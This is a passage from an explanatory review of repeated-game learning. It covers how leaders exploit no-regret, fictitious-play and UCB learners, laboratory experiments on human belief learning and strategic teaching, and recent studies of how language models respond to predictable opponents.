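The words "very nearly" in step 2 need care. Deng and colleagues assume that the learner loses at least some fixed amount δ each time its reply is not an exact best reply. But the leader's mixtures can depend on the length of the game, so δ may shrink toward zero as the game gets longer. If it does, their argument fails.

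Hartline's proof avoids this problem. If the learner tolerates a loss of r per round, the constraints in the leader's linear program loosen by r, and the leader's best payoff rises to at most V + Cr, where C depends only on the game. The leader's average payoff is therefore at most V plus C times the learner's swap regret per round.

C can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. Right is the better reply whenever the leader might play Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if ε is 0.01 and the learner plays Left every round while the leader plays Up in half of them, the learner's swap regret is 0.005 per round and the leader averages 0.5.

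A learner can get low swap regret by using a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. The learner runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each reply, and each algorithm recommends a mixture of replies. The learner picks one algorithm at random and follows its recommendation. It sets the probabilities so that the chance of picking the algorithm for Left, for example, equals the overall chance of playing Left. Each algorithm then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the chance that the learner picked it. The algorithm for Right therefore learns mostly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play Right.

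This defeats the leader's plan in the switching game. When the learner moves to Right, the leader is playing Bottom, and Mid is a better reply to Bottom than Right is. Right's algorithm has little memory of the 500 earlier rounds of Top, so the learner soon moves on to Mid.

The learner is no longer count-based, since the order of the leader's actions now matters. It also learns more slowly. For a learner with n possible replies, Hartline's bound on swap regret is √n times the bound on ordinary regret, so a learner with ten replies needs ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

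### Learners with only two replies

If the learner has only two replies, low regret is enough to cap the leader's payoff in any game. Deng and colleagues prove this in Theorem 7 by showing that low regret then implies low swap regret.

A learner with two replies, X and Y, could have replaced every Y with X, replaced every X with Y, or exchanged the two throughout. The first change affects only the rounds in which it played Y, and the second only those in which it played X, so the gain from the exchange is the sum of the other two gains. Each of the first two changes amounts to playing a single reply in every round, so a no-regret learner could have gained almost nothing from either, and therefore almost nothing from the exchange.

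With three replies, a loss in one group of rounds can offset a large gain in another. In the switching game, the learner would have gained 449 points by playing Mid whenever it played Right, but lost 448 by playing Mid whenever it played Left, so its ordinary regret was only one point.

The theorem doesn't protect plain fictitious play, which first needs noise or some other source of low regret.

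### Where the cap doesn't apply

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) describes low swap regret as sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary for protection in ordinary repeated games. But a learner with a limited budget, such as a bidder in a series of auctions, can't guarantee even low ordinary regret against every sequence of actions, because it doesn't know whether to spend now or save. The paper gives such learners a different rule that stops the leader from gaining from their predictability, but the rule guarantees low regret only against a leader that doesn't change its strategy.

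The cap can also fail with several learners. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match the leader's action, 0 or 1, while the leader wants them to choose differently. Both use Blum and Mansour's construction and see the same record, so their mixtures are identical. If the leader favors one action, both learners settle on it and the leader earns nothing. The leader can instead alternate to keep both mixtures close to even, so the learners choose differently about half the time. Hartline adds that the leader may also be able to exceed the cap in games with private information or several moves per round, unless the learner meets a stricter condition than low swap regret.

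### Why a capped leader can still choose the outcome

Low swap regret doesn't stop a leader from steering the learner to the Stackelberg outcome. As Hartline points out, the leader can do this by repeating its Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly if the learner's best responses are tied.

This can lower the learner's payoff considerably. In the game between two firms discussed earlier, both earn 13 at the equilibrium. If the leader chooses High slightly more than half the time and Medium otherwise, the learner's best reply is Low. The leader then averages almost 15.5 and the learner about 9.5. Because the learner has only two replies, low regret guarantees that no plan earns the leader more than 15.5 in the long run, but the learner still earns about 3.5 less than at the equilibrium.

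The learner could refuse to follow by always choosing Medium. A leader that knew this would choose Medium too, and both would earn 13. But if the leader chose High anyway, the learner would earn 6 per round instead of the 7 it could get from Low, so it would lose its no-regret guarantee. Refusing to follow also isn't always desirable, because in the stag hunt a leader can raise the learner's payoff from 3 to 4.

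### Hiding the learner's payoffs

The learner has some protection if the leader doesn't know its payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a leader that knows only that the learner has no regret can't always reach the Stackelberg value. Their proof uses two possible learners, shown here with their small constant set to 0.1:

| Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns | One-sided learner earns | Matching learner earns |
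|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-sided learner always prefers Right, so the leader earns at most 0.1, by playing Bottom. The matching learner prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. Mixing Top and Bottom equally leaves this learner indifferent, and the leader earns 0.5 if the learner breaks the tie in the leader's favor. The learner then also earns 0.5.

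The matching learner can do better by imitating the one-sided learner and always playing Right. To do well against the one-sided learner, a leader has to play Bottom almost all the time. Right is the best reply to Bottom, so the matching learner loses nothing by imitating. It earns nearly 1 per round, while the leader gets only about 0.1.

If the leader plays Top too often, the imitation starts to cause regret. The matching learner therefore tracks how far the leader has strayed from Bottom and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm once this passes a limit. The limit grows more slowly than the length of the game, so the learner has no regret whatever the leader does.

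This protection is limited because the proof constructs a learner for each leader, using knowledge of how much that leader is willing to experiment. It doesn't show that any particular learning rule hides the learner's payoffs. Fictitious play reveals them, since the leader can see the frequencies at which the learner switches.

Zhang and colleagues also identify conditions under which the leader can succeed:

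- **The leader can estimate the payoffs quickly.** If this takes a vanishing share of the rounds, the leader can then play a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg mixture and get close to the Stackelberg value.
- **Each player has two actions, and the learner always shifts toward the better reply to the leader's last action.** The direction of each shift shows which reply is better, so the leader can find the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range.
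- **The leader knows exactly how the learner updates its mixture.** For a class of gradual rules that includes Hedge, the leader can repeat each of its actions and work out the payoff differences from the changes in the mixture. If the updates are noisy, it needs more repetitions.
- **The learner has low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds.** Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that a leader can learn to steer such a learner. The learner has to respond to whatever the leader is doing now, so it can't keep up a pretence for long.

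Low swap regret caps the leader's payoff, but it can also make the learner easier to figure out, which helps the leader reach that cap sooner. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites another result from the 2023 paper, about a family of games. To get close to the cap, the Stackelberg value, the leader needs a number of rounds exponential in its number of actions against a particular mean-based learner, but only a polynomial number against any learner with low swap regret.

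Handina and colleagues show that a good simulator of the learner also removes the exponential delay. The leader can restart the simulator any number of times to test one mixture after another.

### Acting as if the payoffs were different

Handina and colleagues also consider a leader that receives a prediction of the learner's payoffs but doesn't know whether it is correct. The leader wants to earn nearly the Stackelberg value if the prediction is accurate and to have no regret if it isn't. Their Theorem 3.13 states that in some games no method guarantees both against every learner with low regret, even if only learners with low swap regret are considered.

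In the proof, the learner acts as if it had different payoffs. When the leader plays a mixture that should produce the Stackelberg reply, the learner instead plays the best reply under the false payoffs. If the leader gives up on that mixture, it misses the Stackelberg value even though the prediction was right. If it persists and the learner's payoffs really are different, it ends up with regret. However patient the leader is, some learner can keep up the pretence longer and still have vanishing swap regret.

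The pretence lowers the learner's payoff in the rounds where it gives an inferior reply. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner ends up better off than if it had followed, though the learner does in Zhang and colleagues' example.

The result fails in two-by-two games if the learner has low regret over every long stretch. In Handina and colleagues' example, the learner is predicted to switch replies when the leader plays its first action 70 percent of the time, but the true figure is 66.7 percent. The leader can check the prediction by playing that action 65 percent of the time and 75 percent of the time, each for long enough that the learner settles on a reply. If the replies differ, the true figure lies in between and the prediction is good enough to use. In larger games, checking a prediction can take about as many rounds as finding the Stackelberg mixture without one.

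### Errors in the learner's scores

In zero-sum games, a no-regret learner's total loss can still grow with the length of the game, as long as the loss per round shrinks to zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, ask whether random errors in the learner's scores remove this loss. They study a family of learning rules that includes Hedge, whose step size shrinks in proportion to t^(−ρ), where ρ is between 0 and 1.

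A leader that repeats its equilibrium mixture gains only until the learner stops playing inferior replies. Against a learner that uses Hedge, the total gain stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

A leader that adapts to the learner can gain more. The learner may divide its play among equally good replies in proportions that differ from its equilibrium mixture. A leader that knows these proportions can shift its play slightly toward whatever does best against them. Its total gain then grows at least as fast as T^ρ. In games like matching pennies, the leader can also shift its play back and forth around its own equilibrium mixture and gain from the learner's adjustments. Without errors, this gain grows at least as fast as T^(1−ρ).

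A step size that shrinks faster therefore limits the gain from alternating but allows a larger gain from leaning. Both rates are √T when ρ = 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 points, or 0.01 per round.

Errors that don't build up from round to round leave these rates unchanged. Errors that accumulate can help the learner if ρ is below 1/2, because they push it toward a nearly pure reply that hardly changes when the leader alternates. In matching pennies, the leader's gain then grows only as √T. But the learner could get the same rate without errors by choosing ρ = 1/2.

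### Optimistic learners

Some learners see only the payoffs of the replies they try. A common rule for them is upper confidence bound (UCB). The learner adds a bonus to each reply's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for replies it has rarely tried, and plays the reply with the highest total. The usual guarantee for UCB assumes that each reply's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but a leader can violate that assumption.

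Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, describe a leader that first makes one reply rewarding for the learner, then switches to an action that exploits that reply. They prove that the leader earns more than the Stackelberg value if its gain per round after the switch, multiplied by the number of rounds before the learner stops playing that reply, exceeds the most it can lose during the build-up.

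Their simulations are weak evidence that this happens often. In random ten-by-ten games of 20,000 rounds, the deceptive leader earned about 7,800 points less than one that always played the Stackelberg mixture. In a security game, it earned about 10 points more.

In a two-by-two game designed to favor the plan, the deceptive leader finished about 55,000 points ahead after 200,000 rounds. But it averaged only 0.75 per round, below the Stackelberg value of 10/11 (about 0.91) implied by the payoffs. The game also doesn't meet the paper's own condition. The leader gained about 320 points relative to the Stackelberg value during the 3,526 rounds the learner stayed in the trap, but lost about 910 during the build-up.

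Most of the 55,000 points probably came from breaking a tie. At the exact Stackelberg mixture, both replies are equally good for the learner, and the leader that played this mixture throughout averaged only 0.48. The build-up gave the leader's preferred reply a better record. The leader could have broken the tie with a much smaller sacrifice by adding a small margin to its mixture.

The defense with the clearest evidence is to reset the learner's record after a sudden drop in payoff. When Kocabay and colleagues tried this, the learner left the trap after three rounds instead of 3,526, and the deceptive leader finished 527 points behind the other leader. But a learner that resets too readily will also discard useful experience after a run of bad luck.

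## Do people learn from frequencies, and do they try to teach?

In laboratory games, many people form expectations from an opponent's past actions, but most of them don't follow fictitious play exactly. Some people also act as leaders, accepting lower payoffs for a few rounds to change what the other player expects.

### How people weight the past

Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted a belief-learning model to individual players' choices, using the recency-weighted counts described earlier with a separate multiplier for each player. Some players were close to fictitious play (a multiplier of 1), some to Cournot's rule of expecting the last action again (a multiplier of 0), and some were in between. A model with the same multiplier for everyone fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

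Cheung and Friedman had to infer beliefs from actions. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, asked players for them directly. In their main experiment, 28 students at New York University played this game in fixed pairs for 60 rounds:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to 8, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In equilibrium, both choose Green 40 percent of the time.

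Before each choice, the players wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to choose each color, and they earned up to 10 cents for the forecast. A player who put 70 percent on Red earned 9.1 cents if the opponent chose Red and 5.1 cents if the opponent chose Green. Under this formula, players can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe.

The players chose the best reply to their stated beliefs almost 75 percent of the time. Their choices matched the best reply under fictitious play only about 55 percent of the time, and under Cournot's rule about as often. Random choices would have matched 50 percent of the time.

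The stated beliefs also swung widely from round to round, whereas after 40 rounds a fictitious-play belief can move by at most 2.4 percentage points per round. On Nyarko and Schotter's main measure of accuracy, fictitious play would have predicted the opponents' actions slightly better than the players did, though the players did better on some other measures.

Nyarko and Schotter ran three more versions, with 26 to 30 students each, in which they gave students a new partner every round, stopped asking for their beliefs, or did both. Neither change seemed to affect behaviour much.

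This game is a poor test of how people respond to repetition. A player who keeps choosing the same color is easy to beat, so the players had little reason to make the long runs of one action that a leader would use.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

The main alternative to belief learning is reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have worked well for them. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used such models to track behaviour in three experimental games, including one in which players didn't approach the equilibrium as they gained experience. In the standard version, each action's score starts at a positive number and rises by the payoff whenever the player uses that action. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its score.

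A reinforcement learner can respond to repetition in the opposite way from a fictitious-play learner. Suppose the leader in the stag hunt always hunts stag while the learner hunts hare. Each round, a fictitious-play learner adds to stag the 4 points it would have earned, and adds 3 to hare. A reinforcement learner adds 3 points to hare and nothing to stag, so each round makes it more likely to hunt hare again. It has to try stag to find out that stag earns more.

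Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two accounts in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999). In their model, EWA, the chosen action's score rises by its payoff, and every other action's score rises by a fraction w of what that action would have earned. The player learns only by reinforcement if w is 0, and the scores are the running scores of fictitious play if w is 1. Other parameters set how quickly old scores fade and whether the scores are totals or averages.

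In the stag hunt, when the leader hunts stag and the learner hunts hare, stag's score changes by 4w − 3 relative to hare's, so repeating stag helps the leader in these rounds only if w is above 0.75. When both hunt stag, the change is 4 − 3w, which always favors stag.

It is hard to tell from people's choices which model they follow. When an action does well, reinforcement raises its score, and a belief learner also becomes more confident that the opponent will repeat the move that made it succeed. The models differ mainly in how they treat the actions a player didn't choose. Different beliefs can also lead to the same choice. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, the row player should choose Green whether it thinks the chance that the opponent will play Green is 45 percent or 95 percent.

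Nyarko and Schotter found that parameter estimates could change dramatically when they used stated beliefs instead of beliefs calculated from past actions. A belief-learning model with stated beliefs also fitted their data better than reinforcement or EWA. But the comparison gave belief learning an advantage, because the stated beliefs contained information about each upcoming choice that the other two models didn't have.

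### Finding the leaders in a pair

Teaching is easier to detect when a player's beliefs are known. In *Convergence* (2012), Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues looked for players who kept choosing an action that wasn't the best reply to their own stated beliefs.

In their main experiment, 64 students played two games for 20 rounds each, with a different fixed partner in each game. Both games had three actions per player and a single pure equilibrium, and no other outcome was better for both players. One game was dominance-solvable, meaning that players could find the equilibrium by repeatedly discarding actions that were worse than another action no matter what the partner did.

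If players who departed from their best reply were just making mistakes, they would have chosen the equilibrium action about a third of the time. In the first ten rounds, they chose it 62 percent of the time in the dominance-solvable game and 46 percent in the other game. These figures fell to 54 and 41 percent in the last ten rounds, when players had less time left to benefit from teaching.

About half of the pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there, 17 of 32 in the dominance-solvable game and 16 of 32 in the other. In these pairs, the first player to settle on the equilibrium action did so an average of three to four rounds before their own stated beliefs consistently made it the best reply. The second player's actions and beliefs settled at about the same time. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that sorting players by who settled first could produce part of this difference, but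 the difference was statistically stronger when they left out players who settled in round 1.

Many players also tried to teach and failed. In the pairs that didn't reach equilibrium, 20 players chose the equilibrium action at least three times in a row, in 22 runs altogether. In 16 of the 22, the action wasn't a best reply to the player's beliefs when the run began. The runs lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In successful pairs where one player settled first, the partner followed after an average of 3.2 rounds.

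### Slow learners

Hyndman and colleagues think teaching usually failed because the partner's beliefs changed too slowly. They used the stated beliefs to estimate each player's multiplier, which is higher when beliefs change more slowly. In the successful pairs, the average for players who settled second was 0.56 in the dominance-solvable game and 0.62 in the other game. In the unsuccessful pairs, the average was 0.85 in both games.

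Suppose a learner in the stag hunt starts out certain that the leader will play hare, and must expect stag with 75 percent probability before playing it too. The leader has to play stag three times in a row if the multiplier is 0.56 or 0.62, and nine times if it is 0.85.

Players in unsuccessful pairs chose a best reply to their beliefs more often than successful players did until they settled. The rates were 52 percent versus 45 percent in the dominance-solvable game, and 60 percent versus 48 percent in the other.

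A low multiplier may partly reflect how well the learner understood the situation, so it doesn't necessarily mean a short memory. A learner who realizes what the leader is doing may immediately become certain of the leader's next action, and the model can match this only by giving the earlier rounds very little weight.

One unsuccessful learner doesn't fit the model. The leader chose the same action in each of the first ten rounds. The learner played the best reply to it in three of those rounds, but never stated a belief that justified it. The learner would have earned 37 percent more over the game by sticking with that reply from round 4 on. A learner that relied only on the leader's past actions would have been certain of the leader's next action from round 2, whatever its multiplier. Explaining why ten repetitions didn't convince this learner would take a strong initial belief or some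 suspicion about the leader's plans.

### When teaching is harder

Hyndman and colleagues also made teaching harder, either by hiding the partner's payoffs or by changing partners every round. The table shows how often players chose the equilibrium action in rounds 11 to 20.

| Setting | Dominance-solvable game | Other game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner, all payoffs visible | 64.5% | 55.3% |
| Fixed partner, only own payoffs visible | 32.9% | 17.9% |
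| New partner every round | 36.0% | 7.0% |

A fictitious-play learner uses only its own payoffs and its partner's past actions, so hiding the partner's payoffs shouldn't change its behaviour. The large drop shows that these players were doing more than counting past actions. Less teaching may not explain all of the drop, because players who can't see the partner's payoffs also can't use them to predict what the partner will do.

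Hyndman and colleagues let the players whose partners changed every round continue for another 40 rounds. In the dominance-solvable game, these players chose the equilibrium action 93 percent of the time in the last ten rounds. They seem to have gradually learned to discard the inferior actions, one after another. In the other game, where discarding inferior actions doesn't lead to the equilibrium, they chose the equilibrium action 6 percent of the time.

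Asking players to state their beliefs may have encouraged them to think ahead. Another 40 students played both games without stating beliefs. In the dominance-solvable game, 65 percent of their pairs reached the equilibrium, compared with 53 percent of pairs who stated beliefs. In the other game, the figures were 25 percent and 50 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the second was close.

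### What people choose to teach

Players in that experiment had only one obvious thing to teach. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed three other experiments in which leaders had more choice.

The game in *Dumbing Down Rational Players* (Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) had three pure equilibria, one best for the row player, one best for the column player, and one that was a compromise. After 20 rounds, only 18 percent of pairs had settled on an equilibrium, apparently because both players were trying to teach. After 30 rounds, 53 percent had. Five pairs settled on the row player's favorite, four on the column player's, and none on the compromise.

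*Information and Beliefs in a Repeated Normal-Form Game* (Fehr, Kübler and Danz, 2009) uses a game whose only pure equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. The column player could reach that better outcome by committing to one action, but would have an incentive to switch once the row player had responded. Seven of the 27 pairs settled on the equilibrium. Another six stayed at the better outcome until the last round, when all six column players switched, since this could no longer affect later play. These players had built up an expectation and then broken it, as the leader does in the switching game.

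In the third experiment, *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games* (2009), Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann varied the incentives to teach across four games. Each game had two equilibria, one of them better for both players. The games differed in how much the row player gained by moving to the better equilibrium and how much they lost by playing its action too early. The table shows where pairs had settled after 20 rounds.

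| Gain from teaching | Cost of teaching | Settled on better equilibrium | Settled on worse equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| High | High | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Low | Low | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| Low | High | 26.7% | 40.0% |

The patience condition would suggest this order, since teaching is less worthwhile when the teacher gives up more or gains less. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 15 to 19 pairs, so the order of the middle rows could change if two or three pairs had behaved differently.

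Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) added teaching to EWA in *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*. Some players in their model learn by EWA. Others plan several rounds ahead, using EWA to predict how those learners will react. The extended model predicted behaviour better than EWA alone, including in trust games where one player meets a series of partners.

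The leaders in that model know how the others learn, but Hyndman and colleagues suggest that real leaders have to find out. They may start by assuming their partner learns quickly, then give up if the partner doesn't respond. This would explain why most failed attempts lasted only three or four rounds.

### Teaching someone to take turns

People can also teach each other patterns that a fictitious-play learner could never pick up. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied 192 students in Hong Kong who played one of two games:

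| Choices | Low-conflict game | High-conflict game |
|---|---|---|
| Both Tough | 49 each | 60 each |
| One Tough, one Soft | 98 for Tough, 42 for Soft | 120 for Tough, 20 for Soft |
| Both Soft | 21 each | 10 each |

Tough is always the better choice in a single round. But if the players take turns being Tough, each averages 70 points per round in either game. The students played seven repeated games, each with a new partner, and each game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round.

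A leader can teach turn taking by alternating between Soft and Tough while the partner still plays Tough. Each time the leader plays Soft during this period, it loses 7 points in the low-conflict game and 40 in the high-conflict game. Successful teaching earns 21 points per round in the low-conflict game but only 10 in the high-conflict game. If we spread the losses evenly over the rounds and use a discount factor of 0.9, the patience condition allows up to 18 rounds of teaching in the low-conflict game but only 3 in the high-conflict game.

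Students took turns more often when teaching required a smaller sacrifice and brought a larger reward. When play lasted more than four rounds, 40 percent of pairs took turns in the low-conflict game and 19 percent in the high-conflict game.

Players who had taken turns before were also more likely to be the teacher. Cason and colleagues treated the player who began alternating first as the teacher. If both began at once, the teacher was the one who started with Soft. In 42 of the pairs that took turns, exactly one player had done so before, and that player was the teacher in 29 of them.

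Most successful pairs needed very little teaching. Typically, one player chose Soft in the first round, and the other understood and chose Soft in the second. A few leaders persisted much longer. One student in the low-conflict game alternated for 11 rounds while the partner kept playing Tough. The partner began to take turns only after the student had apparently given up, but the student still came out ahead by the end of the game.

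A fictitious-play learner would play Tough forever, because Tough is the best reply to every belief about the leader's next action. The students who learned to take turns must have recognized the pattern and expected their own choice to affect what the partner did next.

### People against programmed learners

When both players are human, researchers don't know exactly what rule the learner follows. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) solved this problem by having more than 600 people play against computer programs. Participants knew their opponent was a program with a fixed rule, but not which rule.

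The person and the program each played a firm and chose how many units to sell in each of 40 rounds. The price was 109 minus the total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In equilibrium, each firm sells 36 units and earns 1,296 points a round. If the person sells 54 units every round and the program learns its best reply, which is to sell 27, the person earns 1,458 points a round and the program earns 729.

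Most participants played online, where their only reward was a place in a public ranking. These are the average quantities in the main online version:

| Program's rule | Person's quantity | Program's quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 |

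The trial-and-error program kept changing its quantity in the same direction as long as its profit rose. The imitation program copied whichever of the two quantities had earned more in the previous round.

People earned more than every program except imitation. At the average quantities in the fictitious-play row, a person would earn about 1,380 points per round and the program about 960. People actually earned less than that because quantities varied. People facing the fictitious-play program for the first time averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296, while those who came back for another game averaged more. The program's profit settled at a little over 1,000, the highest for any rule that people exploited.

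Fictitious play was harder to exploit than the rule of replying to the last quantity because it adapts more slowly. Suppose a person and a program have each sold 36 units for ten rounds, and the person then switches to 54. The person earns 324 points less in the first round. A program that replies only to the last quantity cuts its own to 27 in the next round. The person then earns 162 points more per round than before the switch and makes up the loss in two rounds.

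A fictitious-play program replies to the average of all past quantities, so it is important to start selling 54 units early. (This description leaves out the program's starting counts and the random noise that Dürsch and colleagues added to both programs.) The person would have to sell 54 units for 20 rounds just to get back to earning 1,296 per round, and would finish the 40 rounds about 2,100 points behind.

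Fewer people kept up a high quantity against fictitious play than against the program that replied to the last quantity. Dürsch and colleagues counted the participants who sold at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the program that replied to the last quantity, 19 percent of first-time players and 32 percent of returning players did so, compared with 13 and 11 percent against fictitious play.

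Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who knew the program's next quantity and always played the best reply for that round. Returning players earned more than this simulated player against three of the programs. They could do this only by influencing the program's later choices. Against fictitious play they earned less, so they probably could have gained more from teaching it.

Some people found cleverer plans than repeating one quantity. Against the program that replied to the last quantity, one participant repeated a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. The 108 units drove the program out of the market for the next round, and the participant then profited as it returned. The cycle's expected profit is 1,520 per round, more than the 1,458 from always selling 54 and only 2 points below the best possible cycle.

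The highest individual scores came against reinforcement learning, but they depended on luck. The top participant averaged 2,117 points per round because the program happened to get stuck at a quantity of around 10. On average, people earned less against reinforcement learning than against fictitious play.

People couldn't teach the imitation program to respond to a large quantity by selling less. If the person sold a large quantity and earned more than the program, the program copied that quantity, and both firms' profits fell. First-time players earned less than half as much against imitation as against fictitious play.

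### People treat human opponents differently

Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), in which Huck, Normann and Oechssler had people play a similar market game against each other. Those players sold about 9 percent less than the equilibrium quantity on average, whereas people playing against programs sold 33 percent more than that quantity. People may sell less against humans because they think it is unfair to push a human opponent into a smaller share, or because they expect a human to retaliate or refuse to give way.

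Some of the aggression against programs came from not paying participants for their profits. Laboratory participants who were paid for their profits sold about 42 units on average, compared with about 48 for those who received a flat fee and about 49 for online participants. But even those paid for their profits sold 17 percent more than the equilibrium quantity, so they were more aggressive than the people who played each other.

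The learning model that described people best also depended on whether they played against humans or programs. Against humans, fictitious play and best reply to the last quantity predicted people's choices better than reinforcement, imitation or trial and error. Against programs, they were the two worst of the five, and predicting that people would repeat their own last quantity did better than either. These two models describe people who respond to past play, and they fit poorly when people are trying to influence what happens next.

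People don't have this advantage over programs in every game. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008), people played against programs that used reinforcement or EWA. The programs were better than people at detecting when their opponent could be exploited. According to Dürsch and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, the games had only mixed equilibria, and the programs responded too weakly to earn significantly more. Dürsch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Giorgio Coricelli in which people exploited a biased form of fictitious play in zero-sum games.

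More recent work supports adaptive learning as a description of how two people play each other. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) found that models of gradual adaptation reproduced much of what people did in two kinds of game. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, average play in some versions was close to an equilibrium in which the same player always gives way, and in other versions the players cooperated. In a game resembling rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies, the players' choices became correlated in a way that earned them more on average than the game's only Nash equilibrium, much as happens when two fictitious-play learners play Shapley's game.

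## Do AI agents respond to repetition in this way?

AI agents respond to repetition in this way only in part. Language models can usually detect when an opponent favors one action, but some don't act on it, and the stronger ones seem to look for patterns that simple counting would miss.

A language model's weights don't change during a game, so it learns about its opponent only from the record of past rounds in its prompt. Most studies test how well models play in general, and very few test what happens when the opponent repeats one action.

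### A hundred rocks in a row

In the most direct test, from *Position* (2024), the opponent played rock 100 times in a row. A fictitious-play learner would choose paper from round 2 on and win at least 99 rounds. The models tested, common open ones at the time, needed only a few rounds to predict that the opponent would keep playing rock. Yet they chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, so they won about a third of the rounds.

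Playing the actions in equal proportions is the equilibrium strategy, which protects a player from any opponent but gains nothing from a predictable one. These models came to expect the repeated action, as they should have, but didn't play the best response to it. The result is weak evidence about current systems, but later studies have found the same kind of gap between expectations and actions in newer models.

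### Where the chain breaks

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in poker, a word game and two-by-two games. In the two-by-two games, the model saw the payoffs and a record of up to 30 rounds, then chose its next action. The opponent had drawn every action from the same hidden mixed strategy, as fictitious play assumes.

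Sobotka and colleagues measured the model's belief about that mixture in two ways. They asked the model to state probabilities, and trained a linear formula to predict the true mixture from the activity inside the network just before it chose. The formula's predictions were more accurate than the stated probabilities. But a second linear formula that used only the payoffs and the record of play did almost as well. The network may therefore just store the past actions, and the first formula may calculate the mixture from them.

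The models failed more at acting on their beliefs than at forming them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best reply to the true mixture scores 100, Llama scored about 34, but it would have scored about 97 by playing the best reply to its internal belief. For all three models, this best reply would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games. The models also earned less than they would have by playing the best reply to their stated beliefs, so the gap doesn't depend on the formula.

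One cause was Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, Llama often chose it with a probability above 90 percent, but when B was the best reply, it chose B with a much lower probability. Listing B first didn't help, because Llama preferred the letter A regardless of the order. Adding the internal belief to the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

### Beliefs over a longer record

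Sobotka and colleagues also tested how beliefs change from round to round. They told the model that the opponent was one of two types. In one example, the first type plays A 28 percent of the time and the second plays it 63 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A the opponent plays multiplies the odds that it is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12.

Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. Updates in fictitious play also shrink, because each new action is a smaller share of the record. But here the correct updates don't shrink, so the models were underreacting. A leader who starts repeating an action late might need more rounds to change the models' beliefs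 than Bayes' rule suggests.

The order of the opponent's past actions may matter too. In round 15, Sobotka and colleagues could recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's internal activity more easily than those from the middle rounds. If Llama's choices also weight the first and latest actions more heavily, Llama isn't a count-based learner. Sobotka and colleagues suggest an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between, but they didn't test it.

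The gap between belief and action is smaller in newer models. In just 8.5 percent of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, could have earned more by following its stated beliefs, but this rose to 28.1 percent in games with three actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed little of the preference for particular letters. Their updates also became less accurate over time, but more slowly.

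### Counting actions or counting sequences

Rock-paper-scissors shows more clearly what the stronger models track. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B with 411 people. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, 90 percent of the time.

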